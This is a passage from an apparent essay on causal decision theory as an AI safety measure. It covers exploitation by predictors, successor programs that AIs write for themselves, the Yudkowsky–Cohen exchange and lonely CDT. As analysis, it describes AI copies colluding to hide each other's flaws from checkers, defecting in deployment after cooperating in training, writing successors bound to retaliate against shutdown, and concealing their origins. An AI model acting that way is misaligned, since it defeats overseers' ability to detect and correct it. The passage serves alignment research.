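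The second repair may interest safety researchers because an agent using it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, defect against its twin, and refuse acausal trades. It would do so because each of these choices is better by a fixed amount whatever the other side does. Designers might therefore be able to prevent this loss and keep the protection they wanted from CDT, although the agent might turn down good bets when its evidence was ambiguous. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their offer as "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory, but they do not say the same of every modified version.

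### Dividing ten dollars

A committed opponent can exploit a causal reasoner without predicting it. In a single round of the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

A proposer following CDT chooses the offer x that maximises:

(10 − x) × P(the responder accepts x)

Suppose a causal reasoner is proposing how to split $10 and knows that the responder will refuse anything under $9.99. A lower offer would leave it with nothing and an offer of $9.99 would leave it with one cent, so it offers $9.99. It does no better as the responder, where it accepts one cent because that is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers no more.

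Switching to EDT would not help. The Alignment Forum's entry *Ultimatum game*, which works in whole dollars, concludes that evidential and causal proposers would both give $9 to a logical decision theorist (a follower of FDT or a related theory) known to insist on it. Both would also accept $1 as responders. An evidential responder has already seen the low offer, so accepting it no longer provides evidence about the offer.

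People, by contrast, almost always accept $5 but refuse more often as the offer falls, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4.

Yudkowsky has suggested a rule for logical decision theorists that resembles this behaviour. A responder who considers $5 fair would accept $4 only 83% of the time, so the proposer would expect 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than from a fair offer. Likewise, a proposer facing a responder who insists on $9 would give in no more than 55% of the time, leaving that responder with at most $4.95 on average. CDT recommends neither policy in a single game, because refusing a low offer or fixed demand that has already been made only loses money.

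Yudkowsky's rule is an informal proposal, and nobody had derived it from a decision theory when the entry was written. It also depends on both sides having similar ideas of fairness. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that capable AI systems may not share such ideas. Each may commit to a large demand before it learns the other's, because waiting would give up its chance to influence the bargain. If two players each insist on $9, both get nothing.

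A causal reasoner's willingness to give in has some value compared with that outcome. When an opponent insists on $9, the causal reasoner accepts $1 and the two reach a deal. If failure to agree would mean a war between two AI systems, bystanders might prefer that one of them gave way. But a causal reasoner that could announce a binding demand first would have strong reason to do so, and it would then no longer give way.

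### When causal reasoners do better

Wei Dai has described a population in which causal reasoners do better than updateless agents. Most of the population is updateless, with a few causal reasoners whom nobody can identify. The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once.

Suppose that 90% are updateless, and take the payoffs from the earlier twin example: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defects. The updateless agents know that they will all choose alike. If they cooperate, the averages are:

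Updateless agent: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Causal reasoner: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

If the updateless agents defected, everyone would get 0, so they cooperate even though they know some partners will exploit them. A causal reasoner in this population would not want to become updateless. If causal reasoners are the majority instead, the updateless agents would lose by cooperating, so they defect too and gain nothing from their theory.

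One reply to Dai is that the game favours small groups, whatever their decision theory. If two groups each cared only about their own members, the larger would cooperate for its own sake and the smaller would exploit it. Dai answered that updateless agents get no such benefit from being in the minority. Another suggestion was that updateless agents should all defect if anyone introduces a causal reasoner, to discourage people from doing so. That would deter a designer, but it would not prevent a causal reasoner from arising by random mutation.

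The causal reasoners' advantage depends on anonymity. If agents could recognise them, the updateless agents would cooperate only with each other and average 0.9, and the causal reasoners would get 0. An AI company's causal reasoner might therefore do well among strangers' AI systems until those systems recognised it as a causal reasoner.

CDT also protects against a trick that works on evidential reasoners. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI investor that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty, who can read the AI's code, writes to ask for money. She has promised to write only if either there is a scandal or the AI will pay on getting the letter, but not both. An evidential reasoner that gets the letter sees paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays any sum below $150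 million. The researcher can predict this, so she writes whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. A causal reasoner does not pay, because paying cannot undo a scandal.

### How closely real agents' choices match

Agents that follow a rival to CDT can gain from cooperation based on correlation only if their choices are linked closely enough to other agents' choices. Soares thinks such links are everywhere, and writes in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* that "Newcomblike problems aren't a special case. They're the norm." Elsewhere he gives the example of a job candidate who is going to be bold in the interview. The candidate will already have a confident manner, which affects how the interviewer treats them.

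DiGiovanni thinks causal explanations cover most of these examples. Resolving beforehand to be bold makes a candidate more confident, so CDT can recommend it. A candidate who arrives looking nervous cannot cancel that first impression by deciding halfway through to be bold. The tickle defence also applies, since the candidate already knows a good deal about their own state of mind.

He also doubts that two agents' choices are closely linked just because both follow FDT. The agents may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. An agent may also have an incentive to make its reasoning differ from its opponent's.

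If he is right, a causal reasoner loses little by ignoring correlation with strangers. In the twin example, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if the other player's choice matches its own with probability above 75%. At 60% it defects, as a causal reasoner does.

But weak links offer less protection against someone who sets out to exploit a causal reasoner. The seller of the two boxes can profit if she is right 51% of the time. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore a stronger reply to people who say that CDT misses out on cooperation than to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

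He adds that causal reasoners can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and one available program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If one player submits this program, the other gets 1 by submitting it too and 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so a causal reasoner submits it. One program reads the other and responds to what it finds, so the reasoning does not rely on correlation. More flexible versions work for programs that are not identical.

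So readable code reduces what a causal reasoner loses, but it also weakens the safeguard. If two copies could submit such programs, they could agree to cover up each other's mistakes, and CDT would recommend doing so.

### How predictable an AI would be

An AI cannot count on good predictors being rare. Its copies are far more alike than the strangers DiGiovanni has in mind. Anyone who has its weights can test an offer on a private copy, then make the same offer to the copy that controls some money. Someone without the weights can still learn a lot by running the test thousands of times as a paying customer.

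Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes a single answer harder to predict, but a seller only needs to know the odds of each choice to profit. Suppose her tests show that a model picks box 1 in 70% of cases and box 2 in the rest. She can leave box 1 empty and put $3 in box 2. The model then pays $1 and receives 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. It could avoid this loss by choosing each box with equal probability, but CDT gives it no reason to do so.

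*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats failures like these as weaknesses that an opponent could exploit even in a very advanced AI. It notes that a causal reasoner might want to rewrite its own code so that it doesn't follow CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would still take both boxes if it faced the problem before making that change.

An AI that buys and sells on its principals' behalf would be an obvious target. A seller who made an average profit of 25 cents per offer would make $250,000 from a million offers. A company would probably notice such losses and could forbid its AI to accept offers whose value depends on a prediction of the AI's choice. That would stop the known versions of the trick, but not a version that the AI and its developers failed to recognise.

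### Who bears the loss

If an AI pursues its principals' goals, they bear the losses from its mistakes. Suppose it is selling a car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value to divide. If the buyer is firmly committed to paying no more than $5,300, a causal reasoner sells at that price, and the owner gets only $300 of the $3,000.

The owner can prevent this by making a commitment first. If the AI has instructions not to sell for less than $6,500, and the buyer learns this before settling on a limit, the buyer has a reason to offer more. Similarly, a company could deny its AI the power to pay blackmailers and say so publicly. These measures work through their effects on other people, so they are compatible with CDT. They carry the usual risk of commitments, since an equally stubborn buyer will walk away.

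Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. He would build a causal reasoner that cared about others. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. A twin who minds the other's sentence as much as her own counts the years together:

| | Other twin silent | Other twin confesses |
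|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

A causal reasoner stays silent because silence is never worse than speaking and may be much better. One suggested defense against blackmail is a sense of pride strong enough that the victim would rather be ruined than pay.

Both changes could be dangerous in an AI. Copies that cared about each other's success would have a reason to hide each other's faults, which CDT was supposed to discourage. A proud AI would refuse to pay blackmailers, but it might also resist people who threatened to shut it down. An AI that cared about its principals would be safer than one that cared about its copies, but it would still lose to the seller and the stubborn buyer, because those losses already fall on the principals.

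If the AI has goals its principals do not share, the loss falls on the AI rather than on them. The developers have its code and can test it as often as they like, so they are better placed than anyone else to exploit its weaknesses. They might be glad that it was easy to exploit, provided that only they could do it.

### When the price is worth paying

The losses are easiest to accept when the AI controls little. If it can spend only $1,000 without approval, no seller can take more than that before a person notices. People can handle threats and large negotiations themselves, and developers can give cooperating copies a shared goal so that they can work together without relying on correlation. Then CDT costs its principals a limited amount of money, while an AI that accepted acausal deals might redirect everything it controlled towards a stranger's aims.

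The comparison changes as the AI gains power. An AI that ran a large part of an economy, or a country's defences, would face opponents able to study it and with strong reason to make binding commitments against it. A hostile AI that could make a credible threat, or refuse to settle for less than nearly everything, might take control of most of what the causal reasoner was supposed to protect. The principals would be just as badly off as if they had lost it through an acausal deal.

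## What a causal reasoner would turn itself into

An AI that follows CDT can foresee what it will lose to predictors and committed opponents. If it can edit its own program, it has an ordinary causal reason to do so, because anyone who later reads the program will see the new version.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two binding promises. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, is to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The second is to give up smoking in a world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of tobacco and cancer. A causal reasoner eagerly makes the first promise because it raises the chance that the predictor will supply the million. It refuses the second because giving up smoking does nothing about the lesion. A self-modifying AI that reasons this way would likewise modify itself to prepare for predictors, but it would still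 pet the kitten in the parasite case.

### The successor's rule

Son-of-CDT is AI researchers' name for the program that a causal reasoner would write to replace itself. Its choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the order of events.

Suppose an AI knows that it or its successor will face Newcomb's problem next month, against a predictor that scans the player's program and is right 99% of the time. If the scan hasn't happened yet, the choice of successor affects the prediction. A successor that takes one box is then worth $990,000 on average, and a successor that takes both is worth $11,000. These are the same figures EDT gives for the ordinary problem.

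If the predictor scanned the AI yesterday, no successor the AI writes today can change what is in the opaque box. A successor that takes both boxes therefore gets $1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box, whether or not that box contains the million.

The best successor therefore takes the order of events into account:

| Order of events | Successor's choice |
|---|---|
| Rewrite, scan, choice | one box |
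| Scan, rewrite, choice | both boxes |

Whether the successor takes one box or both depends on when the predictor got its information, not when it made its prediction. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a predictor that examines the original AI and works out which successor it will write. The forecast may be very accurate, but the rewrite doesn't cause it, so the successor takes both boxes and probably finds the opaque one empty.

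Sometimes the successor will not know when the scan happened. Let u be the probability that the scan came after the rewrite. Programming the successor to take one box in this situation gains 980,000u − 1,000 dollars on average, which is worthwhile if u is above about 0.1%. With these prizes, the successor takes both boxes only if it is almost certain that the scan came before the rewrite.

The general rule resembles that of updateless decision theory (UDT), with an intervention added:

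Son-of-CDT: follow the policy π with the highest Σ P(outcome | do(parent writes π)) × U(outcome), using the parent's probabilities at the time of the rewrite

UDT takes into account everything that depends logically on the agent's policy. Arbital places Son-of-CDT between CDT and UDT because Son-of-CDT takes such things into account only if they are also causally downstream of its creation. It takes one box even when both boxes are transparent, provided the predictor read the new code. It pays in counterfactual mugging if the scan and the coin toss both come after the rewrite. It turns down the seller who puts money in the boxes she expects buyers to leave, unless she is relying on a scan from before the rewrite. In that case it buys a box, as the original CDT agent would.

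The successor's own successors, and every later generation, will also check whether a predictor's information came from before or after the original rewrite. Delaying the rewrite therefore gives predictors time to make scans that all the AI's descendants will treat as beyond their influence. An AI that expects many Newcomb-like problems should rewrite itself as soon as it can.

### When rewriting pays

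The AI must be able to make the change, and the change must last until the AI chooses. The AI must also care about what happens after the next scan. An AI that wants only a high score on its current task has no reason to prepare for a predictor it will meet next week.

The AI must then expect enough scans to justify the effort of rewriting itself. In the example, rewriting gains $979,000 for each future Newcomb's problem. If the AI thinks it has a 1% chance of meeting one such predictor, the rewrite is worth up to $9,790.

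Some predictors, however, reward two-boxers. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon tries to detect whether the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but doing so gives a committed two-boxer $1,001,000 and someone disposed to one-box only $1,000.

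If the demon is also right 99% of the time, a one-boxing disposition costs an agent $980,000 on average each time it faces Newcomb's Revenge. An AI that expected to meet the demon as often as it met the usual predictor would do very slightly better by leaving its program alone. Schwarz thinks neither case is more far-fetched than the other. A commenter replied that people often offer trust or power to those they judge trustworthy, but hardly anyone rewards a willingness to take advantage. That seems right about human society, and it gives an AI dealing with people a reason to expect that rewriting its program would benefit it.

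Blackmail gives a causal reasoner another reason to rewrite itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who can predict an AI investor perfectly from its code. She has a virus that, once released, will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the AI pays her $100 million within a day. Like the blackmailer with the secret, she releases it only if she expects payment. If the AI can rewrite itself before she obtains its code, it should write a successor that refuses to pay, so that she won't release the virus. If she already has the old code and has released the virus, it should write a successor that pays.

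### Which parts of the protection survive

The effect of the rewrite on safety depends on whether it can influence the agents that the successor deals with:

| Other agent | Can the rewrite affect its choice? | Successor's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Distant civilisation that never receives any signal of the rewrite | no | ignores acausal deals and threats |
| Older copy that has had no contact since the rewrite | no | defects |
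| Later copy of the successor | yes | cooperates |
| Stranger who reads the successor's code and responds to it | yes | cooperates if this wins cooperation in return |

Of CDT's protections, the one against distant civilisations survives the rewrite best. Even if a civilisation worked out the successor's program from physics alone and predicted it perfectly, the rewrite would not have caused the prediction. The successor and its descendants therefore give up nothing for Oesterheld's large-universe cooperation. The successor also has no reason to punish people for what they did before the rewrite, as Roko's basilisk would. A participant in an early online discussion of the subject suggested that an AI that started with CDT might be safer for this reason.

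This protection requires the AI to be confident that no signal will arrive. In the Clippy and Stapley example, Clippy loses 1 paperclip by cooperating and could gain 10. If Stapley would copy whatever policy it found in Clippy's new code, Clippy should write a cooperative successor whenever it thinks the chance of Stapley reading that code before choosing is above 10%. If the favour were worth 100 times what the giver loses, the threshold would be 1%. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation also has to consider that the simulator may be reading its new program.

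A causal reasoner's rewrite of itself cannot influence a copy made earlier, even one close by. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that if someone can reprogram one of two copies after the copying but before the game, CDT correctly tells them to make it defect. The same holds if both copies rewrite themselves in separate rooms. Their successors may be identical, but neither rewrite causes the other, so the successors defect against each other and get 0. If the successors could read each other's code before playing, each copy would have a causal reason to write a program that cooperates under suitable conditions.

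The protection disappears with later copies. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the parent writes a program that cooperates with its copies, because every copy will run that program and all of them do better if they cooperate. For the same reason, it would program the two checkers from the earlier example to stay silent about each other's flaws. An AI that helped train the next version of itself could affect every instance of the new model in this way.

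The rewrite can also make the successor more threatening. A causal reasoner with no reputation to protect usually drops a threat that has failed, but it can write a successor that always carries out its threats. People who read the successor's code would then have reason to give in. To avoid being switched off, an AI might write a successor that is bound to retaliate against anyone who tries to switch it off.

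### Philosophers on binding oneself

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and that a theory of rationality is not refuted just because it implies that someone should do so. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should stop believing it. CDT comes close to this when it implies that an agent should replace its decision rule.

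The drug works because the robber can see its effects before he decides what to do. It would be useless against someone who had already acted. Likewise, binding oneself in Newcomb's problem can't affect a prediction that has already been made.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that perfectly rational agents can avoid some losses if they are able to make binding commitments. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She gains ½ a unit from the first, ¼ from the second, and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could bind herself to stop after the first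 hundred, she would keep nearly all the benefit and stay in Eden.

They conclude that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, and that decision theory is not at fault. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects this defence. He argues that Eve would face a different problem if she could bind herself, so her success there does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one. He adds that binding would not help causal reasoners in every Newcomb's problem. If the predictor acts before they are born, they cannot influence the prediction, so they still take both boxes and stay poor. The equivalent for an AI is a predictor that made its prediction from the developers' plans before the AI first ran.

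Meacham also describes "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the start, given its initial beliefs and desires, even if it never actually bound itself. The causal version resembles the updateless CDT in the table near the beginning, and a causal reasoner that rewrote itself in its first moments would behave in much the same way.

Evidential reasoners also have reasons to bind themselves. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines someone betting on baseball games that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she is told, because they offer the larger prize if she wins and the smaller loss if she loses. Over ten games she can expect to lose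 $7, whereas a causal reasoner ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Meacham points out that an evidential reasoner would avoid this loss by binding herself to bet on the Yankees before hearing any announcement.

Arntzenius shows that an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem prefers one box but knows it will wish it had taken both once it sees what they contain. A causal reasoner prefers both boxes before and after looking. It therefore has no reason to protect its choice from new information, but it does have a reason to change itself before a future predictor examines it.

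If a causal reasoner only intends to take one box, and still follows CDT when the boxes arrive, it will abandon its plan and take both. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that such a reasoner should treat its future acts like those of another agent, because it does not directly control them. A successful rewrite therefore has to remove the later decision. In Schwarz's view, a person who has bound himself to take one box no longer decides anything and only carries out the plan, so CDT remains the correct theory of rational choice. Someone concerned with the AI's behaviour has less reason to care whether the successor is deciding or carrying out a plan, because it takes one box either way.

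More control over later choices can even leave a causal reasoner worse off. Schwarz discusses a problem devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a very reliable predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right:

| Agent's choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
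|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that follows Schwarz's preferred version of CDT and makes the decisions one at a time takes one box, bets that the prediction was right and expects about $125. If it could fix both decisions at once, it would be tempted by the $175 in the last row. But deciding to take two boxes would be evidence that the predictor had expected two, which would make the second row look better, and deciding to take one box would make the last row look better again. The agent never settles on a plan, and Schwarz values its indecision at $75. A causal reasoner therefore benefits most reliably from rewriting itself before a prediction, when the new program can still influence the prediction.

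### Yudkowsky and Cohen on exploiting the successor

In 2018 Michael Cohen publicly asked why anyone expected an aligned, superintelligent causal reasoner to fail. He put its chance of success above 99%. He knew it would soon stop following CDT, but he trusted whatever it chose to become. He wanted researchers to spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as specifying goals that refer to the outside world.

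Yudkowsky answered that a logical decision theorist could take almost everything from such an AI by insisting on $9.99 of every $10, as in the ultimatum game. Cohen asked whether the AI could replace itself with something unexploitable before any such rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the rival could treat the successor as it would have treated the original AI.

His argument depends on what the parent regards as fixed. Suppose the parent predicts that a future rival will demand $9.99 from any successor the parent builds, however stubborn. A stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the parent writes a compliant one. The rival makes the demand because it has worked out that the parent will reason like this. If the parent were going to write a stubborn successor regardless, the rival would gain nothing by insisting. But the parent does not count this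 in favour of stubbornness, because it does not see its choice as controlling the rival's policy.

Cohen developed his reply in a later essay urging designers to build a causal decision theorist. He argued that a causal reasoner is the best design if an agent's code affects the world only through the actions it produces. If the code has other effects, for instance because someone reads it, the best design depends on facts that designers may not know. A causal reasoner can investigate those facts and write the best program for the circumstances. Cohen defines Son-of-CDT as that program, and it need not follow any simple rule. For example, if some powerful agent hated a certain kind of program, the causal reasoner would avoid writing one.

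This makes it hard to say whom the rival should exploit. Cohen considered three ways to define a causal reasoner's offspring:

- Offspring could include every agent that comes into existence after a causal reasoner. Human causal reasoners have already lived, so the rival would have to exploit everyone.
- Offspring could include only later agents with goals like the causal reasoner's. Some of those humans had ordinary human goals, so no AI with human-like goals could escape, whatever its decision theory.
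- Offspring could include agents that a causal reasoner created on purpose, together with any agents that those agents created on purpose. But some AI researchers are causal reasoners, used to be, or have parents who were, so an AI they built would count too.

In the last definition, the rival must consider more than one generation of an agent's ancestry, because otherwise a causal reasoner would build an intermediary to create the final agent. Cohen also observed that treating agents differently because of their ancestry is "unfair" by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since the outcome depends on more than how the agents behave.

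Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, that causal reasoners would tend to build. Cohen was not persuaded, arguing that if the rival would treat even one possible program fairly, the parent could write that program instead. The rival could prevent this only by considering who wrote the program, which brings back the problem of defining offspring.

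Cohen's objection shows that a perfect rule for exploiting successors would be hard to state, but a rough rule might be enough for a rival. Suppose the rival can offer an even split of $10, which every successor accepts, or demand $9.99, which only compliant successors accept. The demand has the higher expected payoff if the successor is more than about 50% likely to be compliant. The rival could therefore sometimes mistake a stubborn successor for a compliant one and still earn more on average than by splitting evenly.

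Linda Linsefors, another participant in the discussion, asked how the rival would know the successor's history. The successor could pretend that it had always been a logical decision theorist, or at least leave the rival unsure. By the same calculation, it would need to bring the rival's confidence below about 50%. That might work against a stranger with little information, but it is less likely to work against someone who has old copies of the AI or records of its development. An AI with a reason to hide its origins would also be harder for its principals to oversee.

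Participants in the earlier online discussion disagreed about how much a distant rival could find out. One suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could deduce the laws of physics and the universe's initial conditions, then simulate history to obtain another AI's code. Others objected that random quantum events would prevent this, or that the AI could not learn from the simulation which part of the universe it was in. The rival also has to convince its victim that it is committed. If it does this by letting the victim's own device monitor it as it changes its code, the victim gets advance warning and can rewrite itself before handing over the device.

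Cohen also made an argument that did not depend on defining offspring. If the first advanced AI became powerful enough to prevent any serious challenger from being built, its successor would never meet the rival Yudkowsky described. Even a more limited AI would have to prevent such challengers to meet Cohen's standard of success, so he saw no further benefit in giving it another decision theory. He admitted that relying on this argument would concede a lot to Yudkowsky.

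The argument is weaker if several developers build advanced AI at about the same time. It also leaves out AI from other civilisations. In the earlier discussion, one participant imagined an alien AI that had committed to war with any descendant of a causal reasoner that refused to hand over 99% of its resources. If the rewrite had no influence on this commitment, the successor would treat it as fixed and hand over the resources whenever war would be worse. An updateless AI might have given the alien no reason to make the commitment. The successor treats distant choices as fixed, which protects it from acausal trade but would expose it to this threat.

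### A safeguard that replaces itself

Cohen recommends CDT because he expects a causal reasoner to choose a good replacement for itself, but a designer who wants CDT as a safeguard needs the system to remain a causal reasoner. If the replacement is as good as Cohen hopes, it avoids many of the losses to predictors and blackmailers, but its later copies have a reason to cover for each other. The remaining protection applies only to agents the rewrite cannot influence, so it does little for a developer who mainly wants one instance to check another.

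Cohen suggests thinking of self-modification as creating another agent and then shutting oneself off. A causal reasoner that could not edit its own files could still get much the same result by training a new model or giving its money to a separate program. It could even keep its own code and sign a contract that imposed a large penalty for taking both boxes.

Letting the AI choose its successor also leaves an unsolved philosophical problem to a machine. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he distrusted plans to have an AI answer philosophical questions its designers could not, because the designers would not know whether they had given it a reliable method. Wei Dai would prefer an advanced AI to work on philosophy before committing to any decision theory, but he also regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. For example, an AI might simulate a rival for so long that the rival had a reason to commit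 to a one-sided demand.

If the AI is misaligned, its developers might keep some advantage after the rewrite. They could run a saved copy of the original, see what successor it writes and use that to predict how the real successor will act. Their information would come from before the rewrite, so the successor would treat their predictions as fixed and remain open to exploitation. But they would have to convince it that they had not also looked at its new code. In the Newcomb example, the successor would take one box if it thought there was just over a 0.1% chance that they had looked.

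## Decision rules built to be narrower than causal decision theory

CDT only partly suits a designer who wants an AI to ignore distant agents and its own copies. A causal reasoner adapts to opponents who commit themselves first, rewrites itself if it can, and may consider whether it is a simulation. Some researchers have therefore tried to design rules that take less into account than CDT does.

*Open Problems with Myopia* calls such a rule a "dumb decision theory", because a cleverer agent would get more of what it wants. In full, the five requirements mentioned earlier and Xu and Hubinger's verdicts on CDT are:

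| Requirement | Does CDT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Always defect against its own copies and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | yes |
| Always try to cheat on acausal deals, by seeming to accept and then not delivering | yes |
| Never doubt which situation it is in | perhaps |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | yes |
| Never turn itself into, or build, an agent that breaks these rules | no |

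The three yeses are uncertain, because an agent that fails the requirement on doubt can fail the others as a result. A causal reasoner that doubts where it is may cooperate with its copies, as Dorothea did with her twin. Xu and Hubinger also want an agent that cannot bind itself in advance. CDT does not guarantee this, since a causal reasoner will bind itself whenever it can and expects to gain by it.

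For the requirement on doubt, they point to a design by Michael Cohen and colleagues in which the AI plans with only the single most probable model of the world. A commenter replied that this helps an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation but probably isn't, and makes matters worse if the AI thinks it probably is. In the earlier example, a thirder was 91% confident of being one of a hostile agent's copies. An AI that planned with only its most probable model would act as if it were certain of being a copy.

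The same commenter thought a dumb decision theory might be the best option available, but felt "a sense of doom" at relying on it. The commenter compared it to crocodile wrestlers holding the animal's jaws shut because the muscles that open them are weak. Someone replied that the AI need not be dumb by its own standards, since it might think that agents that trade acausally were giving up utility for nothing.

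### Cutting the links to other agents

Hubinger's next attempt focused on deception instead of Newcomb's problem. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a rule called lonely CDT. The agent starts with an ordinary causal model of its situation, with agents' decisions labelled. Before choosing, it traces every path from its own decision to any other agent's decision and cuts the last link of each path. It treats its own future decisions as another agent's, so it cuts the links to those too. It then chooses the action with the best consequences in the modified model.

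The agent still needs some estimate of what the others will do. It gets one from a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for its own possible actions that does not change as it deliberates. If h is another agent's choice and b stands for each action the lonely agent might take, then:

Lonely CDT: P(h) = Σ P(h | do(b)) × prior(b)

The agent assigns an outcome the same probability whichever action it is considering. Suppose a person opens a door 90% of the time when asked and 10% of the time otherwise, and the agent's prior probability of asking is ½. The agent then puts the chance of the door opening at 50% whether it asks or not, so it won't ask if asking takes any effort.

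The agent still knows how people respond to it, because it makes the cuts only while deciding and can go on learning an accurate model of the world between decisions. The rule therefore works more like a restriction on what the agent wants than like a false belief. Someone may similarly want a promotion but not want to get it by flattery.

Related methods cut fewer causal links. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes agents that count only the effects their actions have along chosen causal paths. According to *Human Control* (2023), the older idea of causal indifference is a special case of this approach. A causally indifferent AI prepares for a possible instruction to shut down, but plans as if its actions could not change the probability of that instruction. Its designers have to identify only the link from the AI's behaviour to the instruction, whereas lonely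 CDT requires them to identify every agent.

### Repeated imitation and self-modification

Shimi and Hubinger test their rule on a task in which an AI scores by choosing the same action as a person. Suppose there are ten rounds. In the first nine, the AI knows what the person will choose, and a match is worth 1. In the last round, a match is worth 100. If the AI has failed to match in all nine earlier rounds, the person will copy whatever it does in the tenth. Otherwise, the person chooses at random between two actions. The AI's options are worth:

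Match in the first nine rounds: 9 + ½ × 100 = 59

Fail in the first nine rounds: 0 + 100 = 100

A causal reasoner fails on purpose, and would do so whenever the last match was worth more than 18. Its failures cause the person to copy it later, so no correlation is involved. The robot in the grid example makes the same kind of sacrifice.

An agent using lonely CDT treats the person's last choice as fixed. In each of the first nine rounds, it sees that a match gains 1 and expects no other effect, so it matches every time and gets 59 on average.

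The self-modification task uses an imaginary adviser called HCH, a person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The AI has an internal model of HCH and scores by giving the answer HCH would give. Before answering, it can edit its own program, including the model. If the model gives one answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the AI can match it 75% of the time without editing. Editing the model to always give the same answer lets the AI match it every time, so a causal reasoner makes the edit.

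Lonely CDT removes this incentive. It counts the simulated people in the model and the AI's own later self as agents, so the AI expects the same 75% whether or not it edits its program. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent AI will do whatever takes the least effort, which is to leave its program alone.

Indifference is weaker than the refusal Xu and Hubinger's fifth requirement calls for. Alignment researcher Joe Collman pointed out that a lonely agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its future self was going to produce the same output anyway. For the same reason, it would replace itself with a program that followed a different decision rule if the new program took up slightly less space.

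### Making the AI show its intentions

In another of Shimi and Hubinger's problems, an AI cannot tell whether it is in training or deployed. Take the simplest version, with one decision in each. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and its run ends. If it cooperates in training, it goes on to deployment, where defecting gets 4 and cooperating gets 0. An AI that defects with probability p in both places expects:

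p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²

This is highest when p is ⅝. Always defecting gets a payoff of only 1, and a causal reasoner could not settle on that policy. If the reasoner expected to defect everywhere, it would know that it was still in training, and cooperating once would take it to deployment and a payoff of 4.

A lonely agent always defects. It believes that its choice in training cannot influence the overseer, so it expects to gain nothing by cooperating there. In deployment, it clearly benefits from defecting. Its designers want this behavior because people can see and correct defection in training. Hubinger's aim is an AI that defects in deployment only if it also defects in training.

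The cuts also change what one copy would do when checking another. In the earlier example, a causal reasoner that wanted its copy's plan to succeed hid a flaw, because reporting it would earn 1 point but stop a plan worth 10. If a person decides whether the plan goes ahead, a lonely checker treats that decision as fixed, so it reports the flaw as long as a program awards the point automatically. If the person awards the point, the checker treats the award as fixed too and has no reason to prefer reporting to silence. If software stops any plan that receives a bad report, the checker stays silent, because no agent stands between the report and the plan.

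Lonely CDT would also make an AI resist ordinary blackmail. In the earlier example, a causal reasoner would pay up to 60 units, but a lonely agent pays nothing because it treats the blackmailer's next decision as fixed. The lonely agent would still pay a blackmailer who had handed the punishment over to a machine, if it did not label the machine an agent.

### What the agent can no longer do

As well as requests, lonely CDT rules out deliberately persuading, hiring, teaching or warning anyone. In the ultimatum game, a lonely proposer thinks the responder is equally likely to accept any offer, so it offers nothing, which almost anyone would refuse.

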